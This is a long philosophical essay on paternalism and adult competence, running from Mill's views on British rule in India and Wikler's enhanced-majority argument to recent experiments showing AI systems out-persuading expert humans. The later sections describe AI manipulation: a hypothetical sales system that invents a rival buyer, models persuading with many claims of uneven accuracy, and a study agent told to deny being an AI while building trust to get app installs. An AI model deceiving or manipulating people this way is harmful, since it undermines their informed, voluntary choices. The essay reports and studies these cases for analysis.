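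Mill could answer that a few able officials don't make a nation ready for a parliament. But *On Liberty* requires only that people can improve by discussion, while *Considerations* requires that they can run representative institutions, which is much harder. A people might meet only the first standard, and the liberty principle would then protect them even though they had no parliament. In unpublished notes excerpted by The Victorian Web, Mill called India unfit for representative government "by general admission", but did not identify who held this view.

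Mill's claim about native despots has some support. Chiu and Taylor note that he could point to extortion by princes and landholders, and to the burning of widows. But he also blamed Britain for making some princes worse. British troops protected them from invasion and revolt, which had been the only real checks on their conduct. Some princes then plundered their subjects, and others lost control to armed gangs. Mill held England morally responsible for half a century of this. Earlier British protection had therefore caused part of the misrule that seemed to justify a British guardian.

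British officials did not reliably know better, either. In Bengal, the zemindars were hereditary collectors of rent for the state. Officials mistook them for landowners like the English gentry and gave them the land, which Mill thought was a disaster for the peasants. Chiu and Taylor report that he attributed the mistake to the inability of "ordinary minds" to imagine social relations very different from their own. A competitive examination would not have corrected this. Mill admitted that foreigners "do not feel with the people" and must learn slowly and imperfectly what an average native knows by instinct.

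Mill had a better case for saying that the late Company gained little from governing badly, since it had lost its monopoly of Indian trade in 1813 and the rest of its commerce in 1833. But its earlier record was appalling. *Tolerant Imperialism* (Tunick 2006), which mostly defends Mill, cites historians who hold that the Company's rice monopolies helped cause the famine of 1770, which killed a third of Bengal's population. They also describe wealth flowing out of India and British competition ruining India's new factories.

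Even without trade, the guardians had reasons to stay. The directors controlled appointments, and Mill wanted them to keep enough of this patronage to remain "substantially the Government of India". In the 1858 petition he boasted that India had paid for its own government and defence for about a century, at no cost to the British Treasury. *The Government of India Since 1834* accused officials in newly annexed Satara of pressing peasants for more money when the profits they expected did not appear. This was a reformers' campaign tract, so its claims should be treated with some caution.

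The political theorist Jennifer Pitts accuses Mill of avoiding the question of whether colonial rule was "inherently prone to abuse". This is partly unfair, because Mill wrote angrily about English settlers who treated Indians as dirt, and he designed his trained body of officials to resist the settlers. But Chiu and Taylor, who defend him against Pitts, concede that he never explained why foreign officials would share the interests of the people they ruled. They find this odd because he distrusted even husbands' power over wives, where affection often provides some restraint. His system for India also lacked responsibility to the governed, which he called "the greatest of all securities for good government".

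The results were mixed even by his own standards. Mill credited the Company with better infrastructure, health care and schools, and would have asked critics to compare its rule with that of actual Indian princes rather than an ideal. Political training went much more slowly. Chiu and Taylor found that in 1871 fixed rents, an early stage of his programme, were still only a resolution for the northern provinces. When the committee asked in 1852 whether Indians might join the governing council, he answered, "Not, I should think, at present".

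Mill had explained in *Considerations* why this kind of delay does harm. Even under a good despot, people stop thinking about public affairs, because few will bother to think when nothing can come of it. He also warned that a government can bring people through one stage in a way that leaves them unfit for the next. If a ruler closes the highest posts to people until they show they can fill them, they lose their main reason to learn how.

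### Who decides that the ward has grown up?

Mill expected British rule to end. He told the committee that, if properly managed, it might last until Indians were "qualified to carry on the same system of Government without our assistance", but he gave no date and described no test. In 1833 Parliament had passed a clause against excluding Indians from office because of their colour, which Thomas Macaulay, then an MP, called a "noble clause". An opponent of the Company quoted Macaulay's words back at him twenty years later, in UK Parliament's *Government of India Adjourned Debate*. Mill acknowledged that the law had removed every legal bar, but said that the exclusion continued in practice and must continue until Indians were "very much improved in character". The British officials who held the posts would judge whether they had improved.

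Parliament reviewed the arrangement in 1813, 1833 and 1853. Mill cited these reviews in the petition as proof of good government, since Parliament had renewed the Company's powers each time. But the reviewers answered to British voters, so they could more easily detect the Company cheating Britain than Britain keeping India too long.

Mill also told the committee that Britain could not keep its ascendancy if Indians controlled the army. He was probably right, but this meant that some signs of readiness for self-rule would count against granting it. An India able to command its own defence would be mature by most standards, but it would also be able to end British rule.

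Resistance did not count as a sign of readiness either. In the petition, Mill reported that the mutiny was said to have come from "unfounded apprehensions of danger to religion", and he took most of the population's loyalty as evidence that the Company's policy worked. If obedience shows that the guardian is good and revolt shows that the ward is confused, nothing the ward does can count against the guardian. But Mill also demanded a searching inquiry into the causes of the mutiny and condemned the hatred of Indians it had stirred up in England.

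The petition describes Indian judgement quite differently. Mill predicted that Indians would distrust direct rule by the Crown. They would see Britain abolishing a system without saying what was wrong with it, while loud voices demanded an attack on their customs, and would conclude that the two were connected. So when Indians' fears helped the Company's case, he thought they could reason well from evidence.

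Mill judged settlers' resistance differently as well. In *Considerations* he compares England to a bullying elder brother and says it kept meddling in its colonies until a rebellion in Canada gave it "notice to desist". He treated the Canadian rebellion as a lesson to England about its own conduct, whereas the petition attributed the Indian one to a misunderstanding among the rebels. He may have had reasons for the difference, since a soldiers' mutiny is not the same as a colonists' revolt. But someone who believes a people is immature will find it easy to explain away its objections.

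### How far the defence of Mill succeeds

Mill's defenders deny that he wanted to turn Indians into Englishmen. Tunick argues that Mill used "civilization" to mean the rule of law and the ability to cooperate, for instance against famine and disease. In an 1836 draft letter, Mill supported state funding for colleges teaching India's classical languages and opposed Macaulay's policy of spending the money only on English education. The president of the Board of Control overruled him. Tunick also stresses the words "if held at all" in Mill's account of dependencies. Mill said that nations already ruling others must do so for the people's benefit, but he did not say that advanced nations had a duty to conquer others.

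Tunick goes further and claims that Mill never suspended the liberty principle for "uncivilized" peoples. He relies on Mill's remark about the polygamous Mormons that no community has a right to force another to be civilized. Chiu and Taylor read the remark more narrowly, arguing that the exception did not apply to the Mormons because missionaries could reason with them. Their reading is more convincing because Mill says outright that liberty has "no application" before people can improve by discussion.

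Mill is easier to defend against the charge of racism. He called it vulgar to explain differences in conduct by inborn nature. He argued that Irish tenants seemed lazy only because their leases left them nothing to gain from hard work, and that elsewhere the Irish worked as hard as anyone. James Hunt, who founded the Anthropological Society of London, attacked him in print for refusing to accept that some races were innately unfit. On Mill's view, any people could qualify for self-government.

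Mill reported with approval that Britain's colonies "of European race" had full control of their internal affairs, and he explained the difference by their stage of civilization. But without a test for individuals, even a standard that has nothing to do with race can sort people by race when officials apply it to whole populations. It matters that Mill sincerely meant the rule to be temporary, but Indians still had no means of ending it. In his last years he became more pessimistic about colonial rule, as settlers' violence in India, New Zealand and the West Indies undermined the case for it.

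### If every adult became a ward

Some of what went wrong in India happened because British officials underrated Indians' ability to reason and to govern, and overrated their own understanding of the country. By contrast, a government that called adults vulnerable would be right if an AI system could change almost any adult's mind on almost any subject, with falsehoods as easily as with truths. Experiments could confirm whether adults were that vulnerable.

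The other faults would remain, because they came from the way Britain set up the guardianship. Suppose a government created an agency to decide which AI systems adults could safely talk to. If the agency also decided when adults no longer needed it, its staff would have the same reason as the Company's officials to conclude that they still did. Parliament could at least review the Company from outside, but the agency's human reviewers would be wards themselves, and would depend on the agency or on an AI system to tell them whether people were ready.

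Money would create a similar problem, because a company that sold protection against persuasive machines would earn more the longer people needed it. A real gap in ability would make this worse, since people who couldn't recognize manipulation would also struggle to notice their protector exploiting them. An AI guardian, however people chose it, would raise the same worry about its owner.

It would also be harder to say when the wardship should end, since AI systems keep improving. Mill at least measured Indians against a system of government that stayed roughly the same, so they could in principle reach the standard. A government could fix the standard by naming in advance the tasks people must manage, such as spotting a false claim in a sales conversation, and could let its powers lapse on a set date unless people outside the agency voted to renew them. Britain could have made similar commitments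 to India without thinking any better of Indians.

Dissent is the hardest case. When the Company's defenders blamed a revolt on unfounded fears, they were guessing about the minds of people they hardly knew. With a superhuman persuader, the gap in ability would be real, and the machine really would have caused some of the objections to the guardian. An official who dismissed objections on that ground would sometimes be right, and would then have a far more plausible excuse than the Company ever had for dismissing all the others. The usual safeguard is to let people vote the guardian out without asking how they formed their opinions, but a persuader that could plant objections in people's minds could also change how they vote.

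## An enhanced majority: is competence fixed or relative?

British officials in India overestimated the gap between their own abilities and those of the people they governed. The American philosopher Daniel Wikler imagined a case with a real gap, in which drugs, implants or genetic changes make most people far more intelligent than today's adults while a minority keeps ordinary minds. If people of ordinary ability may now restrict adults who are far less able, may the enhanced majority restrict people of ordinary ability?

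Wikler's story tests the idea that an adult becomes like a minor whenever somebody else is far enough ahead. Although the story has no persuaders in it, people who worry about superhuman persuaders often assume this idea is true.

### Wikler's argument

Wikler first raised the problem in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979), whose title uses the standard medical term of its day for mild intellectual disability. Many adults with such a disability hold jobs and run a home, yet other people could stop them, for their own good, from signing contracts or handling their money. Wikler asked what gives people of normal ability that right. If they have it only because they are more intelligent, gifted people have the same right over people of normal ability. Almost nobody accepts that, so anyone who defends the restrictions needs another justification.

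Wikler returned to the problem thirty years later in a chapter called "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement". According to *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Bostrom and Savulescu's (2008) introduction to the book that contains the chapter, he starts from the fact that people have unequal abilities. Egalitarians claim only that all competent people should have the same civic status. People whom the law judges incompetent may lose the vote, control of their money and even the freedom to go where they like. Wikler then supposes that enhanced people are as far above a normally intelligent adult as that adult is above someone the law now treats as incompetent. He tentatively concludes that, in some circumstances at least, the enhanced might have a duty to treat everyone else paternalistically.

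The people who look after a man with severe dementia are obliged, not just permitted, to stop him from wandering into traffic, and they would wrong him if they didn't. If enhanced people stood in the same relation to the rest of us, leaving us free could count as neglect.

An enhanced majority could arise without coercion. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a decent liberal state in which genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and voluntary. The state may persuade, subsidize and nudge, but it never overrides a refusal. Many citizens distrust the government, scientists and drug companies, so they refuse enhancement for themselves and their children, much as many people refused COVID-19 vaccines. Those who accept it become healthier and more intelligent, cooperate better and grow richer.

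An enhanced voter in that country might come to think this restraint was a mistake. She could cite the refusals as proof that some people are not guided by good evidence, which is close to Mill's reason for excluding people from liberty. But the people she wanted to restrict would include the refusers' grandchildren, who never refused anything.

### Two rules and three people

Wikler distinguishes two accounts of competence. On the threshold view, everyone above a fixed level of capacity is competent, however capable others are. On the comparative view, which Wikler calls relativistic, competence depends on how far a person falls short of those who could decide for them. Let c be a person's capacity, t the fixed level, g the capacity of the best available guardian, and d the largest gap between g and c at which the person still counts as competent.

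- Threshold view: a person decides for herself if c ≥ t.
- Comparative view: a person decides for herself if g − c ≤ d.

Some invented numbers show where the views disagree. (They are not IQ scores, and real capacity is not a single number.) Suppose Rosa has a capacity of 60 and Tom has 100, with t at 70 and d at 30. On the threshold view, Rosa needs a guardian and Tom does not. The comparative view gives the same answers, because Tom exceeds Rosa by 40 and nobody exceeds Tom. If Ingrid then arrives with a capacity of 180, Tom needs a guardian on the comparative view, because she exceeds him by 80, but he still doesn't need one on the threshold view.

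| | Capacity | Threshold view, before and after | Comparative view before Ingrid | Comparative view after Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 60 | ward | ward (gap of 40) | ward (gap of 120) |
| Tom | 100 | decides | decides | ward (gap of 80) |
| Ingrid | 180 | decides | not yet there | decides |

On the comparative view, Tom loses control of his life because somebody moved to town, though he still reads contracts and pays his bills as well as he did the week before. If someone with a capacity of 250 arrives, the gap of 70 makes Ingrid a ward as well. An enhanced majority that used the comparative view to govern Tom would have to accept the same treatment from whoever surpassed it next. Whether its members would accept that is a good test of whether they believe the view, though the view could be correct even if they would hate to live under it.

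The comparative view also faces a problem today, because some people are already much more gifted than Tom. If Tom's neighbour has a capacity of 145, the gap is 45 and Tom needs a guardian. A defender could raise d to 50, which frees Tom and keeps Rosa, who is 85 points behind the neighbour, as a ward. But if the neighbour then emigrates, the best remaining guardian is Tom, who is only 40 points ahead of Rosa, so she regains control of her life. The defender may find this sensible, since a guardian who is only a little better may not be worth having. But that reason concerns how much good a guardian would do, not whether Rosa is competent.

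Defenders of the threshold view have to explain why extra ability stops mattering above the line. The natural explanation is that people need ability for particular tasks. Someone who passes the eyesight test may drive, although a fighter pilot sees better, because safe driving takes only so much eyesight. If Tom can already do what running his own life requires, Ingrid's extra 80 points give her no authority over him.

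### The farm and the city

If the threshold depends on the tasks, it also depends on society, which sets many of them. Wikler illustrates this by contrasting a farm with a city. A man with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on his family's farm, where he feeds the animals, mends fences and sells eggs at the gate. In a city, he would have to deal with a lease, a bank loan, benefit forms and three changes of bus. He may now need someone to make some of his decisions, though his mind has not changed. Cities can also make his life easier, because they have more services and more people to ask, so the threshold should reflect how difficult the tasks are with that help.

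An enhanced majority could do to everyone else what the city does to him. People with capacities around 180 would write contracts, ballot papers and medical leaflets for people like themselves. If an ordinary life in their society took a capacity of 120, the threshold t would rise from 70 to 120. Tom, at 100, would then be incompetent on the threshold view too, although he had not changed. On that view, Ingrid's arrival alone does not make him incompetent, but the changes she and her friends later make to the town can.

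Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, treats exclusion from political life as a harm that enhancement might do to people who remain unenhanced. Adults of normal ability already think themselves entitled to set up democratic institutions that some disabled adults can't understand. By the same reasoning, far more capable beings might be entitled to set up arrangements too sophisticated for us, even if this excluded us. Because this is a harm to others, Mill's liberty principle would let society restrict enhancement to prevent it. But Douglas doubts that such harms obviously outweigh the benefits of enhancement, which might include lower prices, faster science and help with pandemics. A society kept simple enough for everyone to understand might never find cures for the illnesses of the people it was trying to protect.

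Wikler considers whether Tom might claim a right to live in a society simple enough for him to manage. If Tom has this right, so does Rosa, who could make the same demand of people like Tom today. Wikler had already argued in 1979 that the position of the line between competence and incompetence is partly a matter of justice, because society helps to place it. Complicated contracts benefit people like Tom but cause people like Rosa to lose control of their affairs.

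A compromise may be possible, because competence varies from one matter to another. The enhanced could make complicated deals among themselves while keeping everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or agreeing to an operation, as simple as they are now. If they could easily do this but didn't, they would have little justification for citing Tom's incompetence.

### Whether persuasive AI would raise the threshold

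Persuasive AI could raise t in a similar way. Suppose Tom wants life insurance. He could probably choose an adequate policy with a leaflet and a quarter of an hour. He would need much more ability to get the policy he wanted if the insurer's system talked to him for as long as he would listen. The system could use information about his worries, and data from a million earlier customers on which arguments work on which people. A persuader that beats humans only at selling insurance would just make buying insurance harder, but one with a large and general advantage would also make it harder to borrow, vote, choose a doctor, or do almost anything that involves listening to someone with an interest in the outcome.

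A city's bus map doesn't change when somebody learns to read it, but a persuader can adapt to its customer. If Tom takes a course and reaches 120, the system may find a subtler approach that takes 140 to resist, and Ingrid might need 200. People would then have no fixed level to reach. In the extreme case, every human being would fall below the line, and the threshold view would no longer separate people who need help from people who can give it.

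Lawmakers could also reduce the difficulty again by giving every customer two weeks to cancel a policy, or by forbidding insurers to tailor sales talk to individuals. Either rule might bring the task back within Tom's reach without anyone deciding for him. Tom might also have his own AI adviser. If its help adds 25 points, he and the adviser together reach 125 and clear a threshold of 120. If the insurer secretly pays for the adviser, its help may subtract points instead.

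Society has less reason to put up with difficulty of this kind. The complicated institutions of an enhanced majority would presumably produce things simpler ones could not, such as better medicine, but when an insurer uses a persuader to sell people policies they don't need, the extra difficulty mostly benefits the insurer. The case for restraint is weaker where a persuader does good, for example by getting patients to take their tablets.

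### Replies on behalf of ordinary minds

The philosopher Michael Gentzel replied to Wikler in 2023 with his Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". He argues that classical liberalism authorizes competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not authorize enhanced people to restrict people of ordinary ability. If he is right, Wikler was wrong to treat the two relationships as parallel. Gentzel also suggests that classical liberalism could protect other disenfranchised groups if enhancement made existing inequalities worse.

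Mill's standard, an "ordinary amount of understanding", supports this reply. But what counts as ordinary depends on the population. In 1859 the word described people like Tom, and in a country where most people had a capacity of 180 it would describe people like Ingrid. To protect Tom, a liberal has to tie the standard to what running a life requires, and also needs a further principle to stop the majority from raising those requirements and then using them against him.

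An enhanced majority might be tempted to break that principle. It would gain little by taking away Tom's vote, since it would win elections anyway, but it might gain a good deal by managing his land or savings. Intelligence alone wouldn't make the majority fair. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues accept that worries about solidarity are justified if enhancement is only cognitive, but they argue that biomedical enhancement could also strengthen tolerance, solidarity and the willingness to argue with opponents rather than coerce or manipulate them. A majority with those virtues would presumably try to convince Tom before taking control of his affairs.

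The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives a more general reason for treating such lines as fixed. He defines a person as a being who can reason about what to do and take part in practices of holding one another accountable. He holds that all persons have the same moral status, however well they reason. On his view, if technology improved Ingrid's reasoning, she would be an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* describes and disputes this view.

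But someone can have full moral status without being competent to decide for themselves. A child counts as much as her mother does, yet she can't refuse a vaccination. Buchanan's view therefore gives Tom a strong objection if Ingrid sacrifices his interests to her own, but a weaker one if she only wants to manage them for him.

Agar replies to Buchanan that a threshold can be strong or weak. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects status; above a weak one, moderate improvements don't, but very large ones might. Agar's example is a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students within a class vary a good deal, but only a large difference moves someone to another class. The equality we see among human beings fits either kind of threshold, because the differences between us may all be moderate.

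Even if Agar is right, his argument does not make Tom a ward. When a school opens an advanced class, its intermediate students do not become beginners. Higher status for Ingrid might mean that her life should come before Tom's in an emergency, and Agar thinks it would be wrong to create beings with such claims on us. But saving her first would not be paternalism, since nobody would be doing it for Tom's good.

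Agar also thinks that ordinary people could not describe a status above their own, and should defer to enhanced beings who understood it, as a mathematics student defers to someone much better at the subject. He has sincere beings in mind, but Tom might have no way of checking whether Ingrid was sincere.

The political philosopher David Estlund combines elements of both views. His *Epistocratic Paternalism* compares paternalism with epistocracy, roughly political rule by the wise, and holds that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge in either case. Taking over becomes plausible when one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. Rosa falls below the competence threshold, and Tom is 40 points ahead of her. Suppose his decisions would add 30 units to her well-being, but losing her own choices would take away 25. The net gain of 5 may well be too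 small to justify letting him decide for her. Tom is above the threshold, so Ingrid would not be justified in taking over from him even if she would do much better.

That conclusion about Tom assumes that low competence and a large improvement are both required. If a bigger improvement can make up for higher competence, a guardian who could improve Tom's life enormously might be justified in taking charge. Estlund thinks the prohibition on taking charge is unlikely to be absolute, so this remains possible. A company whose AI adviser chose better than its users would have a strong incentive to argue for such a trade-off.

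### Two rights within competence

Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that competence consists of two rights, whereas both simple views treat it as a single thing. One is the power to consent, which lets a person permit something that would otherwise wrong her, such as an operation. The other is the claim against paternalism, which makes it wrong for others to override her decision for her own good. In their view, the claim against paternalism requires more ability than the power to consent.

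Their example is Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for many years. His donation centre offers to take plasma instead, but he can't remember the difference long enough to compare the two, and he just wants to give blood. He also has leukaemia and could join an early trial of an experimental drug. The trial's main purpose is to find out what the drug does to the body, but he is convinced the drug will cure him. It seems wrong to stop him giving blood, but also wrong to leave the decision about the trial entirely to him. A standard of competence demanding enough to keep him out of the trial, such as the one American clinicians commonly use, would also stop him giving blood.

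One solution is to raise the standard for competence as a decision becomes more dangerous. Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed this, although Buchanan treats personhood as one fixed threshold. Bromwich and Millum reply that danger and difficulty are different things. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, but she can't follow the arguments about an extra X-ray, where little is at stake. A standard based on risk could let her decide about the X-ray but not the surgery, even though the surgery is the decision she understands. By the same reasoning, officials who want to show that adults are incompetent would have to show that a persuader had made the decision harder, not just that it could do them great harm.

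Bromwich and Millum base the power to consent on the capacity to value. Roughly, a person values something if she believes it worthwhile, has feelings about it that she regards as fitting, and treats it as a reason to act. Medhi takes pride in helping others, so he can consent to giving blood and to joining the trial.

The claim against paternalism depends on the capacity to be responsible for one's actions, which Medhi has probably lost. His carers may therefore intervene in the trial, which could seriously harm him, but they have no good reason to intervene over the blood.

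Bromwich and Millum argue that the claim cannot rest on the good of choosing for oneself, because a careful paternalist will already have counted that good. If interference would still leave the person better off overall, appealing to that good again adds nothing. A responsible person can instead accept the consequences of her choice and refuse help, and others should then normally exclude the harm to her from their calculations. This is probably Tom's best defence against Ingrid, because it does not depend on Ingrid being mistaken or selfish.

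It also gives him some protection when society grows more complicated. To be responsible for a decision, a person must understand the relevant information or the implications of not having it. Tom may not understand a contract written for people with a capacity of 180. But he can understand that he doesn't understand it, and that he might lose his house if he signs anyway. He can then refuse to sign, pay for advice or take the risk knowingly.

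### Intelligence and influence

Wikler's case concerns people who are less intelligent than others, but being less intelligent is different from being unable to resist someone's influence. If Ingrid lived at the other end of the country and never spoke to Tom, her existence would not make his opinions any less his own. But a swindler of average intelligence can take a professor's savings by pretending for six months to be in love with her. Bognar notes that plenty of highly educated people believe pseudoscience. The people in his story who refuse enhancement resist good evidence, which is a different weakness from the professor's.

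The remedies differ too. Someone who can't understand a decision may need help from a person who can. The professor could understand a bank statement, but she needs someone to expose the swindler or keep him away from her. Giving a guardian control of her finances for life would address a lack of intelligence that she doesn't have.

Skill at persuading people is also poor evidence of skill at choosing for them. A system might be far better than any human at selling insurance but worse than Tom at working out which policy suits him. If officials measured capacity by the ability to change minds and then applied the comparative view, they could judge the insurer's own system to be the best guardian available to Tom.

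### A competent adult whom a machine has manipulated

Suppose a company's AI system that far outperforms human sales staff talks to Tom every evening for a month. It invents a rival buyer, plays on his fear of dying poor, and gets him to move his pension into a bad investment. On Bromwich and Millum's account, Tom keeps both of his rights because he can still value things and be responsible for what he does. But competence is only one condition of valid consent. People must also have the relevant information, understand what they are agreeing to, agree voluntarily and express their agreement. In discussing adults who groom children for sex, Bromwich and Millum hold that coercion and deceptive emotional manipulation undermine the voluntariness of consent. The same principle would invalidate Tom's agreement, and the company would have no right to his money.

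The manipulation also gives other people a reason to step in. Bromwich and Millum hold that if someone did not act voluntarily, others should approach preventing the harm as they would if it had natural causes. Tom's bank could delay the transfer and tell him that the rival buyer never existed. The bank would be stopping him much as Mill's officer stops the man at the bridge, and it would gain no authority over what he did with his money the following month. If the system had used only true statements and reasons Tom could assess, his consent would be valid and the loss would be his own, however persuasive the system was.

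Bromwich and Millum allow interference with fully competent adults only when it is relatively minor and the harm it prevents is particularly grave. A two-day delay before anyone can transfer their life savings might qualify, even if nobody can prove manipulation. A permanent filter on everything Tom reads would be a major interference, so it would not qualify.

The hardest case is a persuader that manipulates nearly every decision Tom makes. He would have a capacity he could rarely use, and if courts cancelled his choices one by one, he would live much like a ward. Taking the system away would be one way to test whether he had lost the capacity itself. A man with advanced dementia would still lack it after a salesman left. If Tom's judgement returned within days, the fault would lie with the persuader, and the law should restrain the persuader.

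If years of exposure had left Tom unable to reason about his affairs even when nobody was trying to persuade him, he might have lost his claim against paternalism. Someone would have to show this about Tom himself, not about adults in general. Even then, unlike a toddler, he would keep the power to consent as long as he still valued things, and a guardian would have to weigh the good of his directing his own life before overruling him.

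## AI persuaders tested against expert humans

Real AI systems are less powerful than the imaginary one that talked Tom into his bad investment, but researchers have now tested them against people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team registered its plans before collecting data, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

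In the first three experiments, paid participants from an online research site rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten statements about British policy. Each then exchanged typed messages with a stranger, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether the stranger was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, and the researchers counted only opinion change beyond the control group's as persuasion.

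### The contest

The six AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to persuade by supplying information, which had worked best in earlier experiments.

The human persuaders had financial reasons to try hard. The least skilled group, 132 ordinary online workers, earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth received £10 extra. Another 87 were selected from 1,154 people through a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy statements the human persuaders would argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm,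 had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best performer in each of the expert groups won £1,000.

The AI was more persuasive than all of them. It moved people by about 13 points on average, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
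| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coached debaters were members of the same group who came back for a second attempt. They first spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They came back writing longer messages and making about half as many checkable claims again as before. But they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than they had been, which could easily be chance. (The last row of the table compares them with the AI in the second experiment alone.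 In the first experiment, by the same method, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points.)

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, because an average can hide one or two brilliant individuals. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI's average.

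These models therefore count as superhuman persuaders, but only at one narrow task. They are modestly better than experts, by roughly four to six points in a hundred, at shifting a paid stranger's opinion about British policy in a short typed conversation. The researchers did not test politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and they did not test spoken or face-to-face conversations. They also point out that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and the AI might not beat a friend or family doctor whom the listener already trusts.

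Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, typically about ten months after the conversation, the researchers asked the same people for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

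### Why the AI won

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write about 55 words at a time and take 92 seconds per message. These systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

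This is the best evidence about the source of the AI's advantage, because the researchers chose at random who talked to the slowed version. But they changed message length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fast AI that wrote short messages would keep some of its lead.

The researchers think the AI won by getting more information into each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, humans and AIs did not clearly differ in persuasiveness. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. They thought the slowed AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it, while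 their enjoyment and their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much.

It is less clear why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. Mill would have been pleased by the first two explanations and worried by the third, but the data can't distinguish between them.

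Accuracy seems to matter very little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Listeners who heard more false claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard more true ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

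In experiments published in 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each listener's attitudes and background did little, though people have worried about it for years, as Simon (2026) observes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company that rewarded its system only for changing minds could therefore end up with one that makes more false claims, even though no one there asked for that.

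### Getting people to act

The fourth experiment measured donations, because moving a slider after a chat is easy and people often say one thing and do another. Eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise more money for Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over seven years. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

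People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on participants' donations.

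Writing for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the researchers substantially overstate this result, because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound. The objection is fair, since people may readily give away a small bonus they have only just received, and the experiment can't show whether an AI could get someone to sign up for £20 a month.

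The donation study also suggests that information may not fully explain the AI's persuasiveness. The researchers told the AI to describe what a donation achieves, but listeners rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques they were asked about. The largest differences were in getting people to make concrete plans and in leading them from a small commitment to a larger one. Listeners may have given high marks for everything to a partner who had convinced them. If the ratings are right, though, some of the money came from methods that don't offer people reasons.

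*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour such as signing petitions. As Hackenburg and colleagues summarize that work, the effects on behaviour could be uncorrelated with the effects on opinions, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. Measuring changes in opinion may therefore fail to identify a system that is good at getting people to act.

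Friendship can also get people to do things. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the trust-building stage of a common investment scam, in which a criminal befriends someone online for weeks before recommending a fraudulent trading site. They told 22 volunteers they would get to know two people over WhatsApp for a week. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made small typing errors, took a few minutes to answer, went offline at night and had instructions to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

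About ten volunteers (46%) installed the app at the AI's request, compared with about four (18%) at the human's. The volunteers reported more trust in the AI and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One volunteer called talking to it "almost addictive".

These percentages are rough because they come from only 22 people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so the study didn't compare the AI with professional swindlers. The volunteers might also have been more careful if someone had asked them for money.

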